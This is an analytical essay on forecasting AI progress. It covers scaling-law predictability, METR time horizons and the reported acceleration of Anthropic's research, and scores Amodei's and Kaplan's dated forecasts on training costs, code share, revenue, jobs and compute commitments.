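Lourie and colleagues tried to find out how common the well-behaved tasks are. They went back to 46 tasks from an earlier study, which had trained a range of models and claimed that task performance could be predicted from loss. The claim was that scores follow a formula such as

y = a × e^(c × x) + b

where y is the score, x measures the model's loss on held-out text, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Plotting y against e^(c × x) should then give a straight line.

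Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, behaved like this. On the other 28, the scores got worse as the loss fell, changed direction, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or were too noisy to extrapolate.

The choice of held-out text for measuring loss also mattered. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending to a passage, models trained on two collections of web text followed the same curve when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web text. When they measured it on program code, one collection looked much better than the other. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, switching from web text to code reversed which collection looked better. A laboratory using one of these plots to choose its training data could therefore choose a different collection depending on the text it used to measure loss.

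They also compared ten tasks that two research groups had both tested. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one group's results but followed a clean line in the other's. The groups used different model designs and test formats, including different numbers of answer choices.

The 39% figure doesn't measure the share of all abilities that are predictable. In one group's results, the BoolQ task showed no trend only because the models' losses were too close together, and a trend appeared over a wider range of losses. Those models had between 20 million and 1 billion parameters, and models that small mostly guess on hard tests. Larger models might be more predictable. Still, the result means that forecasters have to show that a given task follows a line before extending that line.

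If no single formula fits, a neural network could learn the shapes of the curves from data. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* with a small network called NeuNeu. Its inputs are a model's test scores from the first fifth of a training run and the probability the model gave to each of 256,000 tokens of held-out text. From these, it predicts the scores for the rest of the run. The team trained NeuNeu on 9,504 score histories, which came from testing each of 144 runs on 66 tasks.

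NeuNeu's predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average. The usual method, which fits an S-shaped curve from average loss to score, was off by 3.56 points, even though the team gave it the true future loss. NeuNeu's uncertainty estimates were also reasonably accurate, with 77.6% of the actual scores falling inside a range that should have contained 80%.

One simpler version of the network was given only past scores. Another was also given the average probability that the model assigned to the held-out tokens, which is closely related to its average loss. The version without this average had the smaller error on eight of the ten benchmarks that Hu and colleagues list separately. The average seems to add little or nothing once a forecaster has a record of scores, though the full spread of token probabilities does help.

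This was still a fairly easy kind of forecast. It covered a factor of five in compute, from the first fifth of a run to its end, with the same training method. A laboratory planning its next model wants to forecast ten or a hundred times further, often with a new method. The largest model in the tests had 12 billion parameters.

Capability is easier to forecast when it is averaged over many tasks. Hu and colleagues note that averages over many domains tend to follow smooth curves even when single tasks don't. This helps explain why a capabilities index can rise steadily while users are repeatedly surprised by what the next model can or can't do.

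### Does reinforcement learning have its own law?

These tests all concern pretraining. Since late 2024, much of the gain in ability has come from RL, and Kaplan believes RL has scaling laws too. His main public example is Andy Jones's 2021 study of programs that learned the board game Hex by playing against themselves.

Jones measured playing strength with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A 400-point advantage means ten-to-one odds of winning. Over most of the range, a program with twice its opponent's training compute won about two-thirds of their games, which is odds of two to one. If doubling the compute doubles the odds, the odds are proportional to compute. Elo is a logarithm of the odds, so it rises in a straight line when plotted against compute on a logarithmic axis.

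The lines were flat at the top, where the programs played perfectly. Jones also trained programs on boards of different sizes and found that the compute needed to play well rose predictably as the board grew. He could therefore forecast results on larger boards from experiments on small ones, which took less compute. For language models, an equivalent would be forecasting performance on month-long projects from performance on hour-long ones, but nobody has a measure of projects comparable to board size.

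Patel pointed out to Amodei in 2026 that pretraining had public trends spanning many orders of magnitude in compute, but RL had no publicly known equivalent. Amodei replied that Anthropic sees log-linear gains on maths contests and many other tasks, but he gave no slope, no range of compute, and no count of the tasks that failed to follow a line. The count would be especially useful given the results of Lourie and colleagues.

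Log-linear gains also require exponentially more compute. If each tenfold increase in RL compute adds ten points to a score, going from 40 to 80 takes 10,000 times the compute. A laboratory can sustain such increases while RL is a tiny part of its budget, but not for long afterwards. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 for this reason.

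RL also needs a way to recognise success, which is easy for code that must pass a test but hard for a joke or for taste in research. Kaplan said in 2025 that, in the worst case, people would have to keep building longer and more complex tasks by hand and training models on them, and that enough money was at stake for them to do so. He preferred to have another AI model supervise the work as it progressed. He said it would be ridiculous to train a model to become a professor by waiting six or seven years to see whether it got tenure.

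Amodei compares today's RL to GPT-1, and thinks that training on many kinds of task will bring the same change that broad web text brought to GPT-2. This argument by analogy may be right, but a log-linear curve on maths contests isn't evidence for it.

### Measuring ability in hours

METR's time horizon avoids some of these problems because it is a length of time, which has no upper limit. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has a model attempt the same tasks. It fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. GPT-2's was about two seconds and GPT-4's was a few minutes.

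A model that can complete long tasks may still be unreliable. METR found that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person 4 hours and 49 minutes, but reached 80% only on tasks of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Between those two lengths, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. If the same curve held for shorter tasks, the model would reach 99% success only on tasks that take a person about seven seconds. Kaplan told founders that some uses need 99.9% reliability and that it was more fun to build for those where 70% or 80% is enough.

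The estimated trend depends heavily on the start date. METR originally estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months and noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, though only six data points supported the faster rate at the time. In January 2026 METR released a new version, Time Horizon 1.1, which added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. The table below gives its doubling times and a two-year extrapolation from a horizon of 12 hours, roughly that of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

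| First year of the fit | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon after two years | In 40-hour weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 160 hours | 4 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 570 hours | 14 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 3,500 hours | 88 |

All three lines come from the same measurements. One predicts a model that can do a month of work with a 50% success rate, while another predicts more than a year and a half of work at the same rate. A longer record usually makes a better forecast, unless the process changed partway through, as it may have when laboratories turned to reinforcement learning.

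In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered the horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%. At a doubling time of 89 days, a 20% cut equals about a month of progress, which matters far less than the choice of starting year.

METR also had too few long tasks. To find the length at which a model succeeds half the time, it needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. The upper end of its estimate for Opus 4.5 was already over 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and it reported only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours.

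Some people estimated the missing time horizon by extrapolating from another measure. *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos* converted the rise in Mythos Preview's capabilities-index score into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon and arrived at 87 hours. The arithmetic is correct, but the conversion assumes that the two measures, which had risen together, would keep the same relation in a range where nobody could measure one of them. The measurement still supported only "at least 16 hours".

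### Why would task length keep doubling?

In 2025, an audience member asked Kaplan why slow improvements in loss should bring exponential gains in task length. Kaplan said he didn't know, but guessed that a model that corrects one more mistake might get twice as far.

A simple formula makes the guess more precise. Suppose a model makes m mistakes for each hour's worth of human work, and fails to recover from a share u of them. If the mistakes come at random, its 50% horizon is

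h = ln 2 / (m × u)

A model that makes six mistakes an hour and recovers from 90% of them has a horizon of 1.2 hours. At 95% recovery the horizon is 2.3 hours, and at 97.5% it is 4.6 hours. The improvements in recovery shrink from 5 points to 2.5, but each one doubles the horizon. Kaplan's intuition is correct to that extent.

This still leaves open why the share of fatal mistakes should halve every few months. It could happen if fatal mistakes followed a power law in compute while compute grew exponentially. If compute grows fourfold a year, a seven-month doubling requires an exponent of about 0.86. The 2020 exponent for loss was 0.05, so the ordinary scaling law is far too weak to explain the trend, and RL and better methods would have to account for most of it.

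The formula also predicts that if mistakes arrive at a constant rate, the 50% horizon will be about three times the 80% horizon, but for Opus 4.5 it was nearly eleven times. Tasks of the same length probably vary a lot in difficulty, so a model fails some short ones and finishes some long ones. Kaplan's account could still be true within a single task, but it can't fully explain METR's curve.

The formula also allows for an upward bend. If u falls by a constant amount instead of a constant proportion, say from 4% to 3% to 2% to 1%, the horizon grows by a third, then by half, then doubles. As u approaches zero, the horizon grows without limit, and its line on a logarithmic plot keeps getting steeper.

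### When the line bends upwards

By 2026, Anthropic's trend had apparently become steeper. For anyone extending it, this was a more pressing problem than the flattening that critics of extrapolation usually warn about.

The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews, and saw internal data on benchmarks, training compute and unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement, quoted by thezvi, was that scores on AECI, Anthropic's capabilities index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was less certain overall than that interval suggests,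 and would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI in research, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees with access to the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR called these informal polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's speed is not the same as the company's.

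The factor of two is uncertain. It is a ratio of two slopes, so errors in either affect it, and Infobae notes METR's concern that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The index also measures tasks that are easy to check, so it could overstate the improvement in messier work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR's possible explanations for the lower figure are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

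Outsiders can't settle these doubts because Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that saying exactly what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. That is a reasonable motive, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment, whereas the 2020 paper gave readers formulas and measurements. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's own team had some disagreements about the evidence.

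I think acceleration is nonetheless more likely than not, since even the lowest of these estimates is above 1.

 The size of the acceleration is much less certain than its direction.

It is less clear whether anyone could have predicted this. In April 2026, when Mythos Preview seemed to many people like a sudden leap, Kaplan told Fischer (2026), in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's New AI Model?*, that it was "just kind of the culmination of the trend". The blogger thezvi concedes that, from public models alone, one could argue that progress stepped up once at Mythos and was otherwise unchanged. The later internal models make a steeper trend look more likely. Specialists also missed the change; thezvi recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

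### Which line should a forecaster extend now?

A trend over time works as long as the inputs behind it keep growing in the same way. If AI models have become one of those inputs, the trend feeds back on itself. Let A be the capability score and k its old yearly gain. The new rate of progress is

yearly gain in A = k × s(A)

where s(A) is the speed-up that models of ability A give to research. If s stays at 2, the result is another straight line, twice as steep. If s keeps rising with A, the line curves upwards. If each further gain becomes harder to find, k shrinks and may cancel the speed-up.

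If a typical year before October 2025 brought one unit of progress, the two years from October 2026 would bring two units if the old pace returned, four at a steady doubled pace, and almost nine if the pace kept doubling every year. A forecaster can't tell from one year of faster progress which of these to expect. METR saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the study and it wasn't confident in the conclusion.

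Amodei told Patel in 2026 that the most surprising thing was how few people recognised "how close we are to the end of the exponential". He seems to mean that models will soon match the best human experts across most intellectual work, not that improvement will stop there. An exponential curve has no endpoint of its own, so this one is set by comparison with people. He also rejects the caricature in which someone extends the curve until machines surround the sun, and he expects businesses to take time to adopt what the models can do.

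His remaining doubt is about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel. He says models already apply a good deal of what they learn from checkable tasks to this kind of work, and he is almost sure that this will be enough. The trends in this section can't confirm his view, because time horizons, benchmark indexes and most RL curves all measure tasks with a clear test of success. Forecasters would need a way to score hard-to-check work before they could extrapolate progress on it.

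## How have Amodei's and Kaplan's dated forecasts turned out?

By November 2026, three of the best-known forecasts had passed their deadlines. Amodei was right about conversation and wrong about training costs, and he and his critics still disagree about whether he was right about code. Two more forecasts come due at the end of the year, and another in early 2027. The rest won't come due for years, and several will be hard to score even then.

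Amodei and Kaplan made most of these forecasts in interviews, without naming the data behind the dates they gave. Kaplan (2024) put a forecast in writing in the abstract of *Human Level AI by 2030?*, a talk at CERN, the particle physics laboratory. The last column of the table names whoever has publicly judged each outcome, or whose figures come closest to settling it.

| Forecast | Made | Trend behind it | Deadline | Outcome by November 2026 | Judge |
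| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei: models "on the order of $1B", then "several billion, perhaps even $10B" | Sept 2023 | Training costs, but he expected them to speed up | End of 2024 and of 2025 | Too high for single training runs | Outside estimates |
| Amodei: over an hour's talk, "basically like a generally well educated human" | Aug 2023 | General progress, no fitted line | Aug 2025 to Aug 2026 | Right, on a loose reading | Patel |
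| Amodei: AI "writing 90 percent of the code" | Mar 2025 | None given | June to Sept 2025 | Wrong for the industry, disputed for Anthropic | Amodei; Anthropic's later figures |
| Amodei: "powerful AI", first "as early as 2026", later by early 2027 | Oct 2024, Mar 2025 | General progress | Early 2027 | Not yet | Nobody |
| Amodei: half of entry-level office jobs could go | May 2025 | None given | May 2030 | Open | Nobody |
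| Amodei: Anthropic's revenue passes OpenAI's | Dec 2025 | Growth of both companies | Dec 2026 | Probably right | Press reports |
| Amodei: tenfold revenue growth "bends somewhat this year" | Feb 2026 | Three years of revenue | Dec 2026 | Growth sped up, then slowed | Anthropic's accounts |
| Amodei: "country of geniuses", even odds in one to three years, 90% in ten | Feb 2026 | General progress | Feb 2029, Feb 2036 | Open | Nobody |
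| Kaplan: "plausible" that AI beats people at theoretical physics research | June 2024 | General progress | End of the decade | Open | Nobody |
| Kaplan: a decision on self-improving AI | Dec 2025 | General progress | 2027 to 2030 | Approaching | Anthropic's filing |

### Training costs

In his September 2023 conversation with Midha, Amodei said that the most expensive models cost about $100 million, give or take a factor of two. He expected several developers to have models costing about $1 billion in 2024, and he expected costs of several billion, perhaps $10 billion, in 2025. At the top of his range, costs would rise tenfold each year.

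Amodei didn't say what his forecasts of model costs include. At the narrowest, they cover only the final training run. Adding experiments, failed runs, data and salaries could make the figure several times larger. Developers rarely publish any of these numbers.

Amodei's forecasts for the cost of single training runs were too high. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, cost about $490 million to train. GPT-4.5 probably cost several hundred million, if it used ten times GPT-4's compute on cheaper chips, and that could generously be called "on the order of" $1 billion. His figure of $10 billion for 2025 is harder to defend. If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. At that price, $10 billion would buy about 70 times the 10^26 FLOP that Kaplan gave as the ceiling for most of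 the Claude models of 2026.

Extrapolating the existing trend would have been more accurate. Ben Cottier and colleagues found in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs had grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016. Starting from $100 million in 2023, that rate gives $240 million in 2024 and about $580 million in 2025, not far from the estimate for Grok 4. Amodei is known for extending trends, but here he predicted that spending would rise above its trend because more money was coming into the field. The money did come, but companies spent a lot of it on experiments, RL and serving customers, and less than he expected on single enormous runs.

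### An hour's conversation

Amodei told Patel in August 2023 that a model that seemed like a generally well-educated person, even after an hour or so of conversation, "could happen in two or three years". He said the main thing that might prevent it was a deliberate slowdown for safety.

In February 2026 Patel told Amodei that he had been right. Patel remembered the forecast as saying that people would find it hard to tell the model from a person, which is stricter than the original. The nearest formal test is a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, in which judges chatted by text for five minutes with a person and a model. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of person, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time, compared with 36% without that instruction. The chats were much shorter than the hour in Amodei's forecast, and the experiment didn't test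 whether the model sounded educated. Patel's verdict therefore rests mostly on common experience, though it is hard to dispute.

Patel was still unsatisfied, because he had assumed that such a model could automate large parts of white-collar work. Amodei had not promised this. In 2023 he said that the thresholds for taking over AI research or changing the economy might come later, and that companies would need time to fit the models into their work. He added that he was "skeptical of any kind of precise mathematical or exponential prediction" about how it would go. In the same interview, he wrongly expected that training models for longer tasks would need little additional compute. RL has since become a major expense.

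He also repeated a warning from his Senate testimony that models might, in two or three years, help people carry out large biological attacks. He put the odds at perhaps 50%. Anthropic had spent about six months testing models with specialists, and he said the trend supported the warning. Outsiders can't score the forecast, because he gave no figures for the trend and there is no agreed test of when a model can provide such help.

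### Who writes the code?

Amodei made his coding forecast at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025. In an answer about jobs, he said AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. He said programmers would still have to specify what they wanted. He didn't say whose code he meant, and many listeners took him to mean everyone's.

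On that reading, he was wrong. In October 2025, a month after the later deadline, Alphabet told investors that AI was generating nearly half of Google's code. The share at the average company was presumably lower, since Google develops its own AI and has a strong incentive to use it.

Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that the forecast had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic and many of its customers. He recalled making it eight or nine months earlier, but it had been eleven. If he had made it when he remembered, the last deadline would have been around the end of 2025 instead of in September.

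Anthropic's later figures suggest that Amodei's forecasts were too early. *When AI builds itself*, published by the company in June 2026, says Claude wrote over 80% of the code that engineers accepted into Anthropic's main codebase in May. Anthropic's prospectus reported that Claude wrote over 90% of contributions in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. If the two figures measure the same thing, Anthropic itself passed 90% roughly a year late and also missed "essentially all" by March 2026.

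The figures may measure different things. Amodei could have been counting lines as Claude produced them, before review. If Claude writes 900 lines, engineers write 100, and reviewers reject 400 of Claude's, then Claude has written 90% of all the lines but only about 83% of those the company merges.

Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that Anthropic doesn't define what counts as a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. Anthropic also doesn't disclose how much of Claude's code is used without human corrections. The numbers come from internal systems that no outsider has checked.

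Another figure in the prospectus shows why the definition matters. Anthropic reports that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If people still wrote a tenth of that code, each engineer would be writing 4.5 times as much by hand as in 2024, when people wrote nearly all of it, which is implausible. If they wrote only as much by hand as in 2024, Claude's share would be about 98%. Either the true share by volume is far above 90%, or the company counts contributions and volume differently.

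Claude's share of the code can also rise without replacing any engineer's work. If an engineer writes as much as she always did and Claude adds nine times as much, Claude has written 90% of the code. Patel made a related objection, that compilers have long written all the code that machines run. Amodei agreed that 90% of lines is "a very weak criterion". He listed harder criteria: all the lines, then 90% of a software engineer's tasks from start to finish, then all of today's tasks, and eventually 90% less demand for engineers. He thought coding models were speeding up Anthropic's overall progress by only 15% to 20% at the time, up from about 5% six months earlier.

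Patel also brought up a trial in which experienced developers believed AI had made them faster but got about 20% less done. Amodei answered that Anthropic was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself, and that the gain was visible in its model launches. Launches also depend on compute and hiring, so they were weak evidence of a gain from AI. METR's later estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed is better evidence, though METR was not measuring the share of code.

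Amodei deserves some credit for getting the direction right. By Anthropic's account, Claude was writing a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code before February 2025. A forecast of 90% at Anthropic within 18 months would have been about right, but Amodei gave a timeframe of six months and didn't limit his claim to Anthropic.

### Revenue as a test

Amodei's revenue forecast is the easiest to check because his company reports its revenue. He told Patel that revenue had grown from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. He then said of this growth, "I would even guess that it bends somewhat this year."

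These figures are roughly run rates, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Anthropic now multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds a month of subscription fees multiplied by 12. One very good month can therefore inflate the result.

The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* gives Anthropic's run rate as over $9 billion by January 2026, and Fortune (2026) gives $47 billion for May. Ehsan calculates about $71 billion for the end of September and reports about $81 billion for the end of October. The right-hand column below shows tenfold annual growth from Amodei's starting figure of $10 billion.

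| 2026 | Run rate | Tenfold line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January | Over $9 billion | $10 billion |
| End of May | $47 billion | $26 billion |
| End of September | $71 billion | $56 billion |
| End of October | $81 billion | $68 billion |
| End of December | Not yet known | $100 billion |

Growth of tenfold a year is about 21% a month. Anthropic's run rate grew faster than that from January to May, by about 36% a month, then by only 11% to 12% a month until October, a pace of nearly fourfold a year. Its revenue followed the same pattern. The quarterly figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* imply that revenue rose by about 145% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, compared with the 78% a quarter that equals tenfold a year. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company also returned to an operating loss.

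Whether Amodei was right depends on what he meant by "this year". Growth has clearly slowed since May. But the run rate grew by 14% in October, and growth of 11% a month would be enough to reach $100 billion by the end of December, in which case the year as a whole would show no slowdown. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks growth is probably picking up again in the fourth quarter, while Anthropic warns investors that it will slow, possibly sharply.

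Some investors had become too pessimistic. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* reports that they had cut their year-end forecasts to about $74 billion, but it does not specify what the figure measures. It is very unlikely to be revenue for the calendar year, because Anthropic would need to take in more than $40 billion in the last quarter, over twice the third quarter's total. If it is the run rate, Anthropic passed it two months before the end of the year.

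The simple tenfold extrapolation was only about 16% below the actual run rate after ten months, which is good for a series with three yearly points. Extrapolating from the more recent, steeper growth between January and May would have given a less accurate forecast of about $220 billion by the end of October.

In his other revenue forecast, from December 2025, Amodei said Anthropic overtaking OpenAI within a year was "maybe even the most likely world". PYMNTS puts OpenAI's run rate near $50 billion, which would leave Anthropic far ahead. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported nearly $70 billion in late September, which would have made the two companies almost equal. Amodei will probably be right, though the companies may calculate run rate differently.

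### Why he didn't buy compute to match

Patel asked Amodei why, if he expected a country of geniuses so soon, Anthropic wasn't buying as much compute as it could. Amodei answered that a company has to reserve data centres a year or two before it uses them. If he trusted the tenfold growth trend, he would expect revenue of $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 and would have to order compute on that scale now. If revenue then came to $800 billion, he said, nothing could save Anthropic from bankruptcy.

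Revenue could easily fall much further short than that. If it grows fivefold a year instead of tenfold, $10 billion becomes $250 billion after two years, a quarter of the bill. If tenfold growth arrives a year late, revenue is $100 billion. A company that bought too little compute would lose only some sales and research. Because the losses are so unequal, a sensible person might think the trend will probably hold and still refuse to bet the company on it.

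Amodei said he was more confident about the technology than about how quickly customers would adopt it. He thought trillions in revenue might come one or two years after a "country of geniuses", or at a stretch five. Patel objected that a lab could put the geniuses to work on AI research instead of waiting for customers. Amodei replied that research has diminishing returns to compute, so going from $300 billion a year to $1 trillion would help less than it sounds. He was also cautious about the date of the technology itself, admitting that he would go bankrupt if the geniuses came in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027.

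Anthropic has since made $900.9 billion in commitments, nearly all for compute and related infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Some agreements require payment even for capacity that Anthropic doesn't use. About $70.7 billion is due in the year from October 2026. The company expects to pay $451.6 billion by the end of 2030 and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. If the 2030 total includes the first year, payments from October 2027 to the end of 2030 would average about $117 billion a year.

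October's run rate of $81 billion would not cover that, so Anthropic is betting that revenue will keep growing, but only that it will double or triple. The $117 billion a year is about a ninth of what Amodei would have ordered for 2027 alone had he followed the tenfold line. The bet still carries plenty of risk. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that customers can leave at any time, while the commitments stay.

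Amodei also told Patel that AI companies profit when they underestimate demand and lose money when they overestimate it. Anthropic had told investors to expect profits from 2028. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, when growth was fastest, then lost $567 million in the third as growth slowed and costs rose.

### Powerful AI and a country of geniuses

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay, Amodei described "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and running as millions of copies. He wrote that it could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. Anthropic went further in March 2025, telling the White House that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. By February 2026 Amodei remembered predicting in the essay that "we'll get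 that in 2026, maybe 2027", though he called this a hunch that might be off by a year or two.

Amodei's earlier window for a "country of geniuses" closes in a few months. He told Patel that nobody had one yet and that if anyone did, "we would know it". Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that people still direct the development of Anthropic's models. Amodei's newer forecast of one to three years runs from February 2027 to February 2029, so it begins at about the time the earlier window ends.

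He gives that range roughly even odds. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way, so the outcome will barely affect his score on this forecast. His 90% forecast for ten years would score 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong, but it couldn't be proved wrong until 2036.

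Patel also asked Amodei when an AI could do the job of a video editor who has spent six months learning Patel's tastes and audience. Amodei again guessed one to three years. Patel employs video editors, so he will be able to check this forecast more easily.

### Entry-level jobs

Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He cited no trend in employment, and because he said "could," his forecast won't be proved wrong if this doesn't happen.

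The evidence so far points in the direction he forecast, but the effect is much weaker. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement. Firms can create such a gap by hiring fewer young people, without cutting any existing jobs.

Amodei has also given a reason to expect delay. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei declares "there is no end to the rainbow"* quotes him as saying that AI can only "diffuse at the speed of trust", and he thinks trust is in short supply. If he is right about trust, losing half of these jobs could take more than five years.

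### Kaplan's two forecasts

Kaplan said at CERN only that it was "plausible" for AI to surpass people at theoretical physics research by the end of the decade. No outcome could prove this false, since plausible things often don't occur. He also didn't say whether he meant typical physicists or the best ones. If AI does surpass them, few people in AI are better placed to recognise it than Kaplan, who worked in theoretical physics for 15 years. Recent results in mathematics make the claim easier to believe, but physics research requires judging which theories are worth pursuing, and a program can't check that the way it can check a proof.

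In December 2025 Kaplan told the Guardian that people would have to decide between 2027 and 2030 whether to let AI systems train their own successors. That decision may come early. Infobae reports that Anthropic now thinks it could "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. The company adds that it doesn't expect to be able to safely let AI build new models without meaningful human oversight, and it is considering changing its safety policy to keep people in charge.

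Kaplan's company, Anthropic, is one of the few that will make this choice, so he is partly forecasting his own behaviour. Its commercial position also pushes it toward self-improvement. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making self-improvement the core of the business plan, because Anthropic claims it will lose to rivals otherwise.

### Would an expert panel have done better?

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", who have strong records on other questions. In spring 2026, its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If it does arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The institute's definition is demanding, requiring the AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Even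 so, the panel's median dates are about two decades later than Amodei's.

The panel has a poor record of forecasting benchmarks, and the institute says recent results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it an 8.6% chance. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

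This is a good reason to distrust the panel's caution about benchmarks. It is a weaker reason to change the 2050 date, because doing every desk job better than a strong professional involves much that benchmarks leave out. It also doesn't allow a direct comparison with Amodei, who has not answered the same questions. The panel has to give a probability for a precisely worded event, while Amodei chooses which events to forecast and how to word them. It would be easy to ask him and Kaplan the same questions each year.

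### Do bold forecasts pay?

Anthropic gains from many of these forecasts. It sells coding tools, and Infobae cites a trade publication's remark that the 90% figure also serves as advertising. The cost forecast was useful for raising money. TechCrunch reported in April 2023 that Anthropic was telling investors it needed $1 billion over 18 months for its next frontier model. Five months later, Amodei publicly predicted billion-dollar models in a conversation with one of his investors.

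Amodei can reply that he held these views before he had a company to promote. Forecasts of mass unemployment and biological attacks also invite regulation and public anger, which most firms try to avoid. A sceptic would say that warning about AI's dangers advertises its power. That argument has some merit, but it explains why he speaks so often better than it explains why he believes what he says.

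Amodei's financial forecasts have tended to be too low, which is modest evidence that his forecasts are not mainly salesmanship. The Next Web reports that Anthropic expected $10.9 billion in revenue for the second quarter of 2026 and took in $11.6 billion. The company also became profitable earlier than planned, and Amodei suggested that growth would slow just before it accelerated. Caution with investors can be self-interested too, because companies like to beat their targets. Still, his forecasts have been more careful when money or legal liability depended on them than in interviews.

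### Where the errors fall

One might expect Amodei to forecast AI capabilities well and their effects in the world badly, and the three forecasts whose dates have passed roughly fit that pattern. He was right about conversation, which depends almost entirely on the model. He was wrong about training costs, which depend on what companies choose to buy, and too early on code, which depends partly on how fast people change the way they work.

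Revenue doesn't fit, because the tenfold line has been a decent guide even though revenue depends on customers, competitors and prices. Training costs don't fit well either. Extending the existing trend in spending would have given roughly the right answer, and Amodei's forecast was poor because he departed from that trend. Together these cases suggest that forecasts do better when they extend a measured series, though only tentatively, because there are so few of them and the revenue record covers only three years.

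Amodei's jobs forecast will be a better test, because it is about society and has no data series to extrapolate from. But two people could look at the same labour market in 2030 and disagree about whether he was right. To prevent that, he would need to specify the occupations, the age group, the payroll data and the starting month, and say whether a job that employers no longer advertise counts as wiped out by AI.
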